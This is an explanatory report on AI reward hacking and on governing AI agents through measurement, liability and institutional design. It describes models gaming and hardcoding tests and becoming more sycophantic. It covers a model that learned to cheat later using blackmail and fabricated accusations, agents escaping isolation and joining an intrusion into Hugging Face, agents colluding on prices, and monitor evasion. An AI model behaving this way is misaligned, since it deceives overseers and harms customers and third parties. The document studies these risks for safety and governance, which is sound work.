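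Rates are much lower on ordinary tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 clearly specified problems and nine ambiguous ones. The agents wrote the expected test answers straight into their code on at most 2.1% of the clear problems. They did so on 22% to 44% of the ambiguous ones, which is only two to four problems per agent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer trained by reward without first showing it worked examples.

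Harder and longer tasks are more worrying. *Coding or Cheating?*, from November 2026, selected difficult tasks by how much scores varied between repeated attempts. On these tasks, frontier models tended to get hold of the answer instead of working it out. Some identified the task as a benchmark and exploited it anyway.

*SpecBench* (2026) set 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating-system kernel. Agents saw a specification and one set of tests, while the researchers withheld a second set that any genuine solution should also pass. Every frontier agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. One agent's "compiler", which was supposed to translate programs into a form a computer can run, consisted of 2,900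 lines that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. Some of the gap comes from ordinary bugs, such as features that work separately but not together, but a customer would receive broken software in either case.

Exploitation seems to spread beyond the task where a model learns it, which makes it more than a nuisance in coding tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models which learned to cheat on one exploitable task also cheated on other coding tests, including harder ones, though less often on those. During training, the cheating began as the models' real performance levelled off or fell. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that exploitation also spreads between coding and unrelated conduct. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%,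 and training on sycophancy raised the gaming of code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested for behaviour worse than flattery. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and hinted at exploits such as ending the program before any test could run. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end. They then placed it in very different situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could invent a legal violation by a human colleague to expand its own trading programme. Misconduct in these situations rose as the model learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

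When the training instructions described exploiting the tests as acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Models may generalise from breaking a rule rather than from the exploit itself. Teaching the same idea beforehand failed. After training on 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploits as a useful way to find faults, the model described exploits approvingly but ended up more misaligned than the model trained without the documents. Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no measurable benefit from the permissive instructions.

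Developers also cannot rely on giving a model a good character first. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave models character training before rewarding them on exploitable coding tasks, and the character training did not prevent the exploitation. All of these experiments used tasks that the researchers knew to be exploitable, often with fairly small models, so the rates of exploitation cannot be assumed to hold in the leading companies' own training.

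### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models from human feedback, said in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth and people could no longer stop them. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the lectures and an introduction by the interviewer Rob Wiblin.

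The argument starts with training for high scores, which, according to the published summary of the lectures, produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that a system may then come to regard the restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles to its task. The lectures cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano sees this as close to how a takeover attempt would unfold, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

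Christiano says he has no quantitative model behind the forecast. He feels the odds would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, and he hopes they will be much lower. The experiments support the early part of the argument, since models do exploit scores, hide it under pressure and sometimes behave worse elsewhere afterwards. They do not show whether a model that cheats on tests would go on to seize power. The trend is also mixed. *EvilGenie* found less exploitation over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, and in *SpecBench* the smaller models had the larger gaps. But even someone who rejects the forecast should expect more capable agents to find flaws in a measure that earlier agents missed.

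### Volkswagen and the limits of performance standards

Companies exploit measurements too. American law limits a car's nitrogen oxide emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on laboratory tests to check compliance. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected the test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

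The deception lasted seven years, and regulators learned of it only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road. Regulators had had a warning in 1998, when the EPA sued makers of truck engines that had passed a laboratory test, alleging that the engines changed their fuel mix after some time on the road. The makers disputed the charge but settled for $83 million, a record for the agency at the time, as Coglianese and Nash recall in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

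The law helped the prosecutors because it contained an action rule as well as a limit on emissions. The rule banned "defeat devices", which switch off or bypass emission controls. Without that ban, Volkswagen could have argued that its cars had passed the only test the government set.

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that performance standards can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Volkswagen exploited a gap in monitoring. Poor definitions can do harm even when no one is dishonest, and The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* gives two examples. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them and then left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The first air-bag standard used crash-test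 dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that met it endangered children and smaller adults. In both cases, regulators took years to write a better test.

Coglianese does not conclude that governments should give up on performance standards. Companies can evade any kind of rule, and there is little research on how these standards perform in practice. But companies that are free to choose better methods can also find better ways to cheat, so the money saved on prescribing methods has to be spent on checking results. For the same reason, a pre-launch test for AI agents would need to be supplemented by checks in ordinary use, especially since some models can detect when they are being tested on a benchmark.

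### Work that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed how rewards affect the parts of a job that nobody can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would probably work harder on the basic skills in the tests, but they might spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking or teaching spoken and written expression.

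In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. When measurement is exact, the best reward for each extra unit of the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × *d*

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If a unit of tested learning is worth $10, a unit of untested learning is worth $12, and each extra unit of tested learning displaces half a unit of untested learning, the reward should be $4. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives minus $2, and the school should not reward test scores. If the two tasks support each other, *d* is negative and the reward should be more than $10.

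Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not care, and whose work is worthless without care. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how that effort is divided between the two. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to put all the effort into punctuality. The client should therefore pay a fixed fee, even if punctuality can be measured perfectly.

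Fixed fees have no real counterpart in training by reward, because a model learns nothing when every attempt receives the same reward. The paper's other remedies are easier to borrow. One is to restrict competing activities when results are hard to measure. A company might let a salesperson on commission run more personal errands during working hours than a salaried office worker, whose results are harder to measure. Rules about actions can therefore replace rewards where rewards would distort the work. Another remedy is to put the measurable tasks into one job and the rest into another. A developer could reward one agent for code that passes tests and have a separate reviewer, with no stake in that score, judge whether the code is clear and safe.

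### Seventeen times the code, the same number of users

How effective a technology appears can depend on which outcome is measured. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less common. The estimates below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

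| What is counted | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager would report a gain of 180% by counting commits and 30% by counting releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four.

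The measures higher in the table also count. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the decline from the top of the table to the bottom to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. A company that judged a coding agent by releases alone would partly be judging its own reviewers. Use also depends on whether customers discover an app, and the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves. The measures at the top are quick to collect and easy to attribute to the tool, but an agent can inflate them by writing longer code. Those at the bottom are closer to what people want but depend on many things the agent does not control.

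### Hidden tests and several measures at once

*SpecBench* suggests keeping some tests hidden from the agent. The EPA took a similar step a week after accusing Volkswagen, when it announced that it would screen for defeat devices as part of its checks. Hidden tests make cheating harder because the agent has to do well on tests it has not seen, and the easiest way to do that is often to do the work. But a test stays hidden only while its results don't influence the agent. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the model will gradually learn the hidden test too.

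A monitor can look for cheating directly. In *ImpossibleBench*, language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the simpler tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex ones. Catching half may not be enough. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task has a one in ten chance of earning a point, while a cheat earns a point unless the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches half of the cheats, cheating earns half a point on average, five times as much as honest work. Deducting a point for each cheat caught lowers the average for cheating to zero. The Mercatus Center similarly advises regulators to consider large penalties where evasion is likely. In training, though, the penalty also favours cheats the monitor misses, which raises Christiano's worry again.

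Using several measures helps when they cover different things. Medicine containers, for example, now have to resist children and also open for adults. Requiring a container to pass both tests matters because, under a combined score, a bottle that is almost impossible to open could still pass by being extremely child-resistant. Likewise, an agent that has to write fast, correct and secure code should have to pass a separate test for each. However, more measures take more resources to run, and they still cover only what someone has thought to measure.

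### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

Liability makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it afterwards. It requires no list of forbidden acts or official test, and in principle it covers harms nobody foresaw.

Economists describe the incentive with a simple model. An operator spends *x* on precaution, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *H* and the operator must pay for all of it, its expected cost is

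*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

The operator keeps spending until another dollar of precaution would reduce the expected harm by only a dollar. That is also the best amount for society. But an operator whose assets, *A*, are smaller than the harm, *H*, can lose only *A*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*, where *x* is its spending on precaution and *p*(*x*) is the probability of harm, and spends too little.

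Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $10 million to $5 million, so the precaution is worth $5 million to society. A firm with $100 million in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the precaution cuts its expected payment only from $2 million to $1 million. The firm will not spend $2 million to save $1 million. It would need to have more than $200 million at stake for the savings to exceed the cost.

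Compulsory insurance can cover the damages that the firm could not pay itself. If the firm must insure against the full $500 million, a fair premium, leaving aside the insurer's own costs, is $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. Spending $2 million on the precaution then saves the firm $5 million in premiums. Victims are also more likely to receive compensation. But the policy must be large enough. With only $50 million of cover on top of the firm's own assets, $150 million is at stake, and the precaution is still worth only $1.5 million, less than the $2 million it costs.

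The insurer must also be able to check whether the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise it will charge the same premium either way, and the firm will have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, since its own $100 million is no longer at risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention homeowners with fire insurance, who have too little reason to invest in preventing fires. An insurer of AI agents would therefore need access to logs, test results and security arrangements, and enough expertise to judge them.

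Insurers cannot cover some AI risks. They have no long record of accidents from which to calculate the chance of a new kind of AI failure. Many operators use the same few models, so one fault could lead them all to file claims at once and bankrupt the insurer. Compensation also cannot undo irreversible harm, which is one argument for direct control.

### Current proposals

European law is moving some way towards liability for AI. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses,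 so it would not help customers overcharged by the two selling agents. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025.

In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under a federal law on defective products.

Academic proposals go further. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for harm from the most advanced systems. Weil would also make developers buy insurance, with more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as its model. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and then share the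 cost of a larger accident at any one plant, up to a legal limit. Since they pay for each other's accidents, they have a reason to care about each other's safety. (Another idea, regulatory markets, would have licensed private regulators compete to achieve outcomes that a government sets.)

It is less clear whether insurers would want the business. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, issued optional wording for use from January 2026 that excludes claims involving generative AI. Insurers that adopt it might cover these claims again once they have better data, or if the law guarantees them customers. If they did not, compulsory insurance would in practice ban the activities they refused to cover.

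### Late results, shared causes and near misses

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. If an agent gives bad advice about pensions, the customer may not find out for 30 years. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, and the firm may have closed. The developer also can't wait 30 years to score the advice in training, so it has to use something available sooner, such as the customer's satisfaction or an expert's approval. The agent can then learn to please the customer or the expert instead of to give good advice.

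Other results have several causes, like the two harmless answers that together revealed Dana's salary. Dividing damages among the operators responsible weakens each one's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the agents of three operators together cause the $500 million harm, and any one operator could halve the risk by taking the $2 million precaution. If a court splits the damages equally, the precaution reduces that operator's expected damages by only about $1.67 million, so none of them will take it, even if they can all pay their share. Charging each operator the full $500 million would restore the incentive, but it would collect three times the loss and might drive useful services out of the market.

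Better records can help to trace a harm, and a legal presumption like the European one can leave victims with less to prove. Neither helps when the harm is rare and very large, because damages are owed only after the disaster and may exceed what anyone can pay.

Weil's answer is for courts to add punitive damages when a firm causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, to penalise the risk it took. Regulators could also penalise near misses that did no harm. The AISI incident would be a candidate, since without any resulting harm the institute would probably have owed nothing under ordinary liability.

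A penalty for near misses can work even for a firm that could not pay for the disaster. Suppose the firm with $100 million in assets has a near miss in 20% of years without the precaution and in 10% of years with it. A penalty of $40 million per near miss adds $4 million to the $1 million the precaution was already worth to the firm. The total of $5 million equals the precaution's value to society, and the firm can afford the penalty.

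Somebody still has to decide what counts as a near miss and how bad it might have been, and people will disagree about that much more than about an actual loss. A firm that faces $40 million for each near miss also has a good reason not to look for them. American aviation has dealt with this problem by usually letting pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional violations. AI regulators could likewise charge little for an incident that an operator reports itself and a great deal for one that somebody else discovers.

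## Designing conditions: incentives, institutions and self-correction among AI agents

A discount for operators that report their own incidents gives them a reason to report, but leaves them to decide how to run their agents. Supporters of designing conditions want to govern whole populations of agents mainly in this way. They argue that no central controller can know enough to direct every agent in a large system, because the relevant facts are scattered among the participants and keep changing. Designers may still know enough to choose good rules. Under good rules, each agent does best for itself by behaving well, and when something goes wrong, other participants have the information and the incentive to fix it.

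If this approach works, nobody has to list every harmful act in advance or wait for damage to occur. An agent that trades under a traceable name, with a deposit at stake, has a reason to avoid fraud, including kinds that no rule mentions.

### The gardener, the fishery and the software market

The argument about knowledge owes most to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he compared the economist to a spectator at a ball game. Someone who knows the rules can tell what kinds of moves to expect, but to predict the score they would also need to know the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment. Prices likewise depend on facts scattered among countless buyers and sellers, so an economist can predict the general pattern of a market but not the prices themselves. Hayek concluded that people who want to improve society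 should work less like a craftsman, who shapes the result, and more like a gardener, who provides the conditions for growth. He was criticizing the economic policies of his time and had human economies in mind, not software. His comparison also leaves the gardener plenty of work, such as weeding.

Markets alone do not protect shared resources. A fishing crew that catches more keeps all of the extra fish, while every crew bears the loss of stock. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had solved such problems, and showed that communities can sustain cooperation through rules for membership, monitoring, sanctions and settling disputes (Törnberg, 2026, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*). A fishing village might decide who may fish, let crews check each other's catches, fine a crew that takes too much, and give it a hearing if it objects. Hayek's point about knowledge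 still applies, because the crews know the water better than a distant inspector would, but here people deliberately choose and enforce the rules.

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler brought economic ideas of this kind to software in *Markets and Computation* (1988). One common way to share a processor gives every running program an equal turn. Two programs would each get half the time, but if one split itself into nine, it would get 90%. Miller and Drexler saw this as another overused commons. They proposed that programs buy processor time at auction and pay rent for memory, and that a program nobody would pay to keep should lose its memory.

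Prices would then guide decisions that a central scheduler lacks the information to make. Suppose a program pays $2 an hour to store a result that it would otherwise recompute six times an hour, at 50 cents a time. Storing the result saves $1 an hour. If other programs need memory more urgently and the rent rises above $3 an hour, the program deletes the result, even with no information about which programs need the space or why.

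Miller and Drexler foresaw "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", much like firms in a human economy, because negotiation adds too much overhead to tiny transactions. They also noted that software can prevent one program from taking another's memory, whereas the law can only punish theft.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Game theorists usually start with a set of rules and work out how self-interested players will behave. In mechanism design, they start with the behaviour people want and work back to the rules that would produce it. This is difficult because the players know things the designer does not.

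Auction rules can get around this. Suppose two agents want the same hour on a powerful computer. The hour is worth $10 to one operator and $7 to the other, but nobody else knows these figures. If a controller asks who needs the hour more, both agents have a reason to exaggerate. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the other agent's bid, so the agent with the $10 job can bid $10, win, and pay $7. A lower bid would not reduce the price and might lose the auction. A higher bid would change the result only if the rival bid more than $10, and then the agent would pay more than the hour is worth. Each agent therefore does best to bid what the hour is worth to its operator, whatever the other agent bids.

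Few institutions achieve that much. Most aim for an equilibrium, in which good conduct is each agent's best choice as long as the others behave well too. Even the auction fails if the agents collude, for example if the second agent bids nothing in return for a share of the $7 saved.

Where the best choice for each agent is bad for the group, a sanction can change it. As with fines on operators, the expected penalty must exceed the gain. With a gain *g*, a chance of detection *p* and a penalty *F*, a breach does not pay if

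*g* < *pF*, or equivalently *F* > *g*/*p*

Suppose coordination would earn a pricing agent an extra $30 a week, and the authority detects it in 25% of weeks. To make coordination unprofitable on average, the penalty must exceed $30/0.25, or $120. With a penalty of $100, the agent would still gain an average of $5 a week. Better monitoring allows a smaller penalty; if the chance of detection rises to 50%, anything above $60 is enough.

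Mistaken accusations raise the penalty needed. If the authority also penalises honest agents in 5% of weeks, good behaviour reduces the risk of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, and the penalty must exceed $150. An honest agent would then lose at least $7.50 a week on average. In their version of the condition, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues count both any fine and the profit an agent loses during a suspension as part of the penalty.

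### Repeated dealings, good and bad

Agents can sometimes deter each other from cheating without an authority. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents exchange data every round, and each can cooperate by sending good data or cheat by sending junk. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both cheat, each earns 1. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, cheating earns more whatever the other agent does.

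If they expect to meet again, each can adopt the policy of cooperating until the other cheats and cheating ever after. Let δ (delta) be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with this one, which is lower if the agent is impatient or the dealings may end. The two choices are then worth

cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

cheating now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. An agent that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, and at δ = 0.5 all the later rounds together count exactly as much as the present one.

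The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two agents that always cheat are also in equilibrium. Each agent also has to recognise the other and notice when it cheats. One corrupted file could permanently end cooperation under such an unforgiving policy. A policy that forgives after a few rounds avoids this but deters cheating less.

The same arithmetic applies to cartels. The two sellers cooperate by limiting their sales, and each earns $1,012.50 a week. A seller that cheats by selling more earns about $1,139 for one week, then $900 a week once both compete. The cartel can last if δ is at least about 0.53, a condition sellers would normally meet easily, since next week matters to a business almost as much as this week. Customers, who are not players in the game, pay higher prices. Conditions that help honest agents trust each other, such as stable identities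 and good records, can therefore help a cartel too.

Designers reply that they can choose which kind of cooperation to reward. Collusion earns each seller $112.50 more a week than competition, so with a 25% chance of detection, a weekly penalty above $450 would leave colluders worse off on average than if they competed. A cartel is also harder to sustain with more sellers. With ten identical sellers in the same market, δ would have to be at least 0.75 for the cartel to hold, and any of the ten might accept an offer of leniency. Investigators can search trading records for supposedly independent agents whose prices move together.

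Deciding what deserves the penalty is harder. Two delivery agents might exchange much the same messages whether they are sharing a van, which saves their customers money, or dividing the city between them, which can let them overcharge everyone. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Idowu and colleagues (2026) list telling cooperation from collusion among the open problems in preventing collusion, along with proving who was responsible and keeping up with agents that adapt to the detector.

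### Virtual agent economies and distributional AGI safety

Researchers at Google DeepMind have drawn up the broadest plans for using such conditions on AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with each other faster than people can supervise. They call the resulting markets a "sandbox economy" and expect that, on present trends, nobody will have designed it and its troubles could easily spread to the human economy. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off. One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money.

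Agents could use the currency to settle conflicting wishes. If two personal assistants want the same holiday apartment, the one whose user cares less can give way in exchange for a payment and spend it later on something that matters more to that user. But more capable assistants seem to negotiate better deals, so people with weaker ones might lose a little in every transaction. No single company can make the economy safe, because the economy's openness depends on everybody's choices.

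In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform any task people routinely can, will emerge from many narrower agents working together. Safety work mostly assumes that AGI will arrive as a single model, which its developer can test. For a financial report, one agent might find the company's filings, another extract the figures and another analyse them, while a fourth assigns the work and writes it up. If such a network could handle almost any task, it would be an AGI that nobody had built as a single system, and perhaps nobody would notice that it existed.

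Their defence has four layers: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring and outside regulation. The market rules include:

- **Fees for harm to others.** An agent that adds text to a shared database pays more if the text largely repeats what is already there, because clutter makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate.
- **Deposits.** Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent places money with a third party. It loses the money if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
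- **Safety certificates.** Safety checks cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. A certificate that customers value lets the careful agents charge more.
- **Circuit breakers.** A sudden jump in activity first slows the agents involved or raises their costs. In an emergency, the market can pause all non-essential activity.
- **Internal barriers.** An agent that runs code cannot directly call one that holds data. It has to go through a monitored gateway.

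A large enough deposit solves the problem of an operator that could not pay a penalty afterwards. In the earlier example, the deposit would have to exceed $120, but one far above that would shut out small operators.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. A market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but every channel to the outside can also let harm out. Agents could overwhelm the people who approve transactions at the boundary. They might also learn to stay just below a published limit, much as some agents in the POLIS study requested exactly the visible cap. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to hide some of the conditions that trigger an intervention, though hidden triggers are harder for honest operators to plan around or challenge. The plan also does not replace direct control, since it still requires every agent to be aligned individually.

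### Identities and activity logs

Penalties and repeated dealings depend on knowing who did what. An agent that faces a $120 penalty but can come back under a new name for $5 has at most $5 to lose. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to have a cryptographic key, which lets it sign messages with a signature that others can check but not forge. A central directory would link the key to the agent's legal owner, and the same requirement would cover any agents that the agent helps to create.

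A key identifies an account more reliably than it identifies the model using it. An operator can replace the model behind a trusted name overnight, and the new model has done nothing to earn that trust. Törnberg therefore would hold the operator responsible and wants a record of which model produced each piece of work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose recording events in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later alters an entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An independent copy of the latest code is enough to detect tampering with any earlier entry.

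But a secure log can still contain false entries, and it cannot show what an agent failed to record. If pricing agents could read a complete log of each other's sales, they could also reliably check that everyone was keeping to a cartel. The best design may give regulators much more access than competitors.

### The governance graph

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, combine records, evidence and sanctions in what they call a governance graph. The graph is a map of the official standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In the version that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, from the same group, used for pricing agents, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended. A public rulebook, the manifest, sets out the whole map. One round of enforcement works like this:

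1. The market publishes the quantities, prices and market shares.
2. A monitoring program called the Oracle looks for signs that the firms are dividing the market between them. If it finds any, it opens a case and attaches the evidence.
3. The manifest determines which change of standing the case allows, such as from active to warned.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the agent has the right current standing and that any waiting period has passed. It then makes the change, applies the penalty and records both in the log.
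5. Each agent receives a notice of its standing, the penalties it faces and how it can recover.

The design lets penalized agents recover. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined agent can regain good standing through clean conduct or credits. Without a way to recover, an agent would have little reason to stop colluding and good reason to hide it.

The format of the rules comes from Ostrom's work with Sue Crawford. A complete rule states who must do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they don't (the "or else"). In the market experiment, each firm must choose its quantities independently, and if the Oracle finds evidence of collusion, the firm moves from "active" to "warned". A ban in an agent's instructions usually lacks the "or else". The graph reduced collusion in the experiment, while such a ban made no reliable difference.

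A simpler graph is easier to understand and check. One with only two standings, active and suspended, needs about three settings, but it treats one odd price the same as a long-running cartel. The four-standing version can distinguish between the two, but somebody has to get 18 or more settings right.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that verifying the graph is still far less work than verifying the agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, while designers need to verify the graph only once. This overstates how much work designers save, because they have to establish that the graph's penalties exceed the gains from misconduct and that the Oracle detects misconduct reliably. Both can stop being true when a cleverer agent joins the market, even if the graph stays the same.

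### Törnberg's seven principles and MoltJournal

A market is a fairly simple case because everyone knows roughly what a good price is. Törnberg considers institutions that must produce reliable knowledge as well as cooperation, using scientific publishing as the example. AI agents can write papers much faster than anyone can review them, and ten reviewers running on the same model may all miss the same error.

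| Principle | Application to research by AI agents | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators earn credits for good reviews and spend them to submit papers | Agents write hasty reviews for credit |
| Accountable and contestable authority | Editors earn their powers by performance, and authors can appeal | Established editors entrench themselves |
| Separation of functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, separately from how much attention it deserves | The separate processes may fit together badly |
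| Independent perspectives | Reviewers from different operators and model families give their views before seeing the others' | Different models may still share errors |
| Criticism and correction | The journal rewards replication and links corrections to later work that relies on the finding | Agents flood the journal with pointless challenges |
| Human direction | People set research goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue the stated goals too narrowly |
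| Learning and adaptation | Researchers compare different rules and revise them | Informal habits undermine the new rules |

Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a non-profit journal that applies the first five principles and accepts work from agents through a software interface. The journal publishes its rules as a machine-readable constitution with numbered versions and records activities and decisions in a public log. MoltJournal shows that software can carry out such rules, but it has not yet shown that the rules lead to better science.

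The principles can work against each other. If reviewers share information, they may catch more errors, but they may also talk each other into the same mistake. Paying for reviews produces more of them, and someone then has to check them.

### How the rules themselves change

An institution must be able to change its rules to correct its own errors as well as its members'. Ostrom distinguished everyday rules, rules for changing them, and constitutional rules about who has the power to change them. In a journal, an everyday rule might require three reviews for each paper. A rule for changing it might let editors alter that number after a consultation, and a constitutional rule might let only people decide the journal's purpose. Each level can then correct mistakes in the one below, but agents cannot abolish a rule just because it inconveniences them.

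Numbered versions let anyone who questions an old decision see which rules were in force. With the log, they can also see what happened after a change. For instance, if acceptances rose after the journal introduced review credits, the log might show pairs of operators approving each other's papers.

Törnberg wants researchers to test rule changes before adopting them. They would give two groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, and repeat the trial many times, which is impossible with countries. They would measure what each group achieves separately from whether it keeps to its authorised goals, because a new rule might speed up discoveries but weaken accountability. Such trials cannot show whether the goals themselves are legitimate.

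Agents will also develop practices that no rule describes. In an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to Törnberg, they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed shared conventions and a division of labour. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They had in effect built an institution that worked well for the wrong purpose. Designers therefore have to watch what agents do under a rule as well as whether they comply with it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes much the same point about AI regulation in general, and wants governments to treat each new rule as an intervention to observe and revise.

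### Structure instead of policing

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, takes the argument furthest by comparing two cities. One has no property rights or traffic rules, so officials have to watch and correct every encounter. In the other, clear rights and conventions make cooperation more advantageous than conflict, and the police deal mainly with exceptions. Chai thinks that alignment through human feedback resembles the first city, and wants alignment to rely more on structure.

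In Chai's own design, the modules inside a single AI system would compete for computing resources. A module that helped invent an answer contradicting the system's stored facts would receive fewer resources in later rounds. Chai presents this as a complement to training by feedback. He says people will always have to oversee the system, because the modules might, for example, settle on bland answers that cause no conflict and help nobody. Chai therefore aims for a system whose faults people can see and correct, rather than a faultless one.

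Among separate agents, structure and policing are harder to tell apart. The second-price auction makes bidders honest without policing, and a barrier between two agents removes an opportunity for misconduct. But the governance graph detects offences and punishes them, which is policing by software. The sanction condition includes a chance of detection because it also depends on policing. The designers can fairly promise less need for policing, and policing that is more predictable and uses fewer resources.

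They also assume that agents respond to incentives in roughly the way the formulas require. An agent has to understand the penalty, connect it with its own conduct and give it enough weight. A language model has no money of its own to lose, so if it avoids a fine, that is because its training and instructions lead it to treat lower profits as bad. An agent that pursues some goal outside the market might accept any fine the market can impose. The threat of future punishment also has little effect on an agent that keeps no memory from one week to the next.

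Pierucci and colleagues accept that AI systems may lack the guilt and concern for reputation that help human institutions work, and see this as a reason to rely on explicit penalties. But an agent's response to penalties is no more guaranteed than its respect for norms, since both depend on how its developer trained it. Törnberg accordingly treats the response as something to test by experiment.

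Designers could instead penalize operators, who do care about money. To avoid a fine, an operator has to change its agent's behavior through training, instructions or supervision. The incentives therefore give the operator a reason to use direct control, and they work only as well as that control does.

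## The case for keeping control of the systems themselves

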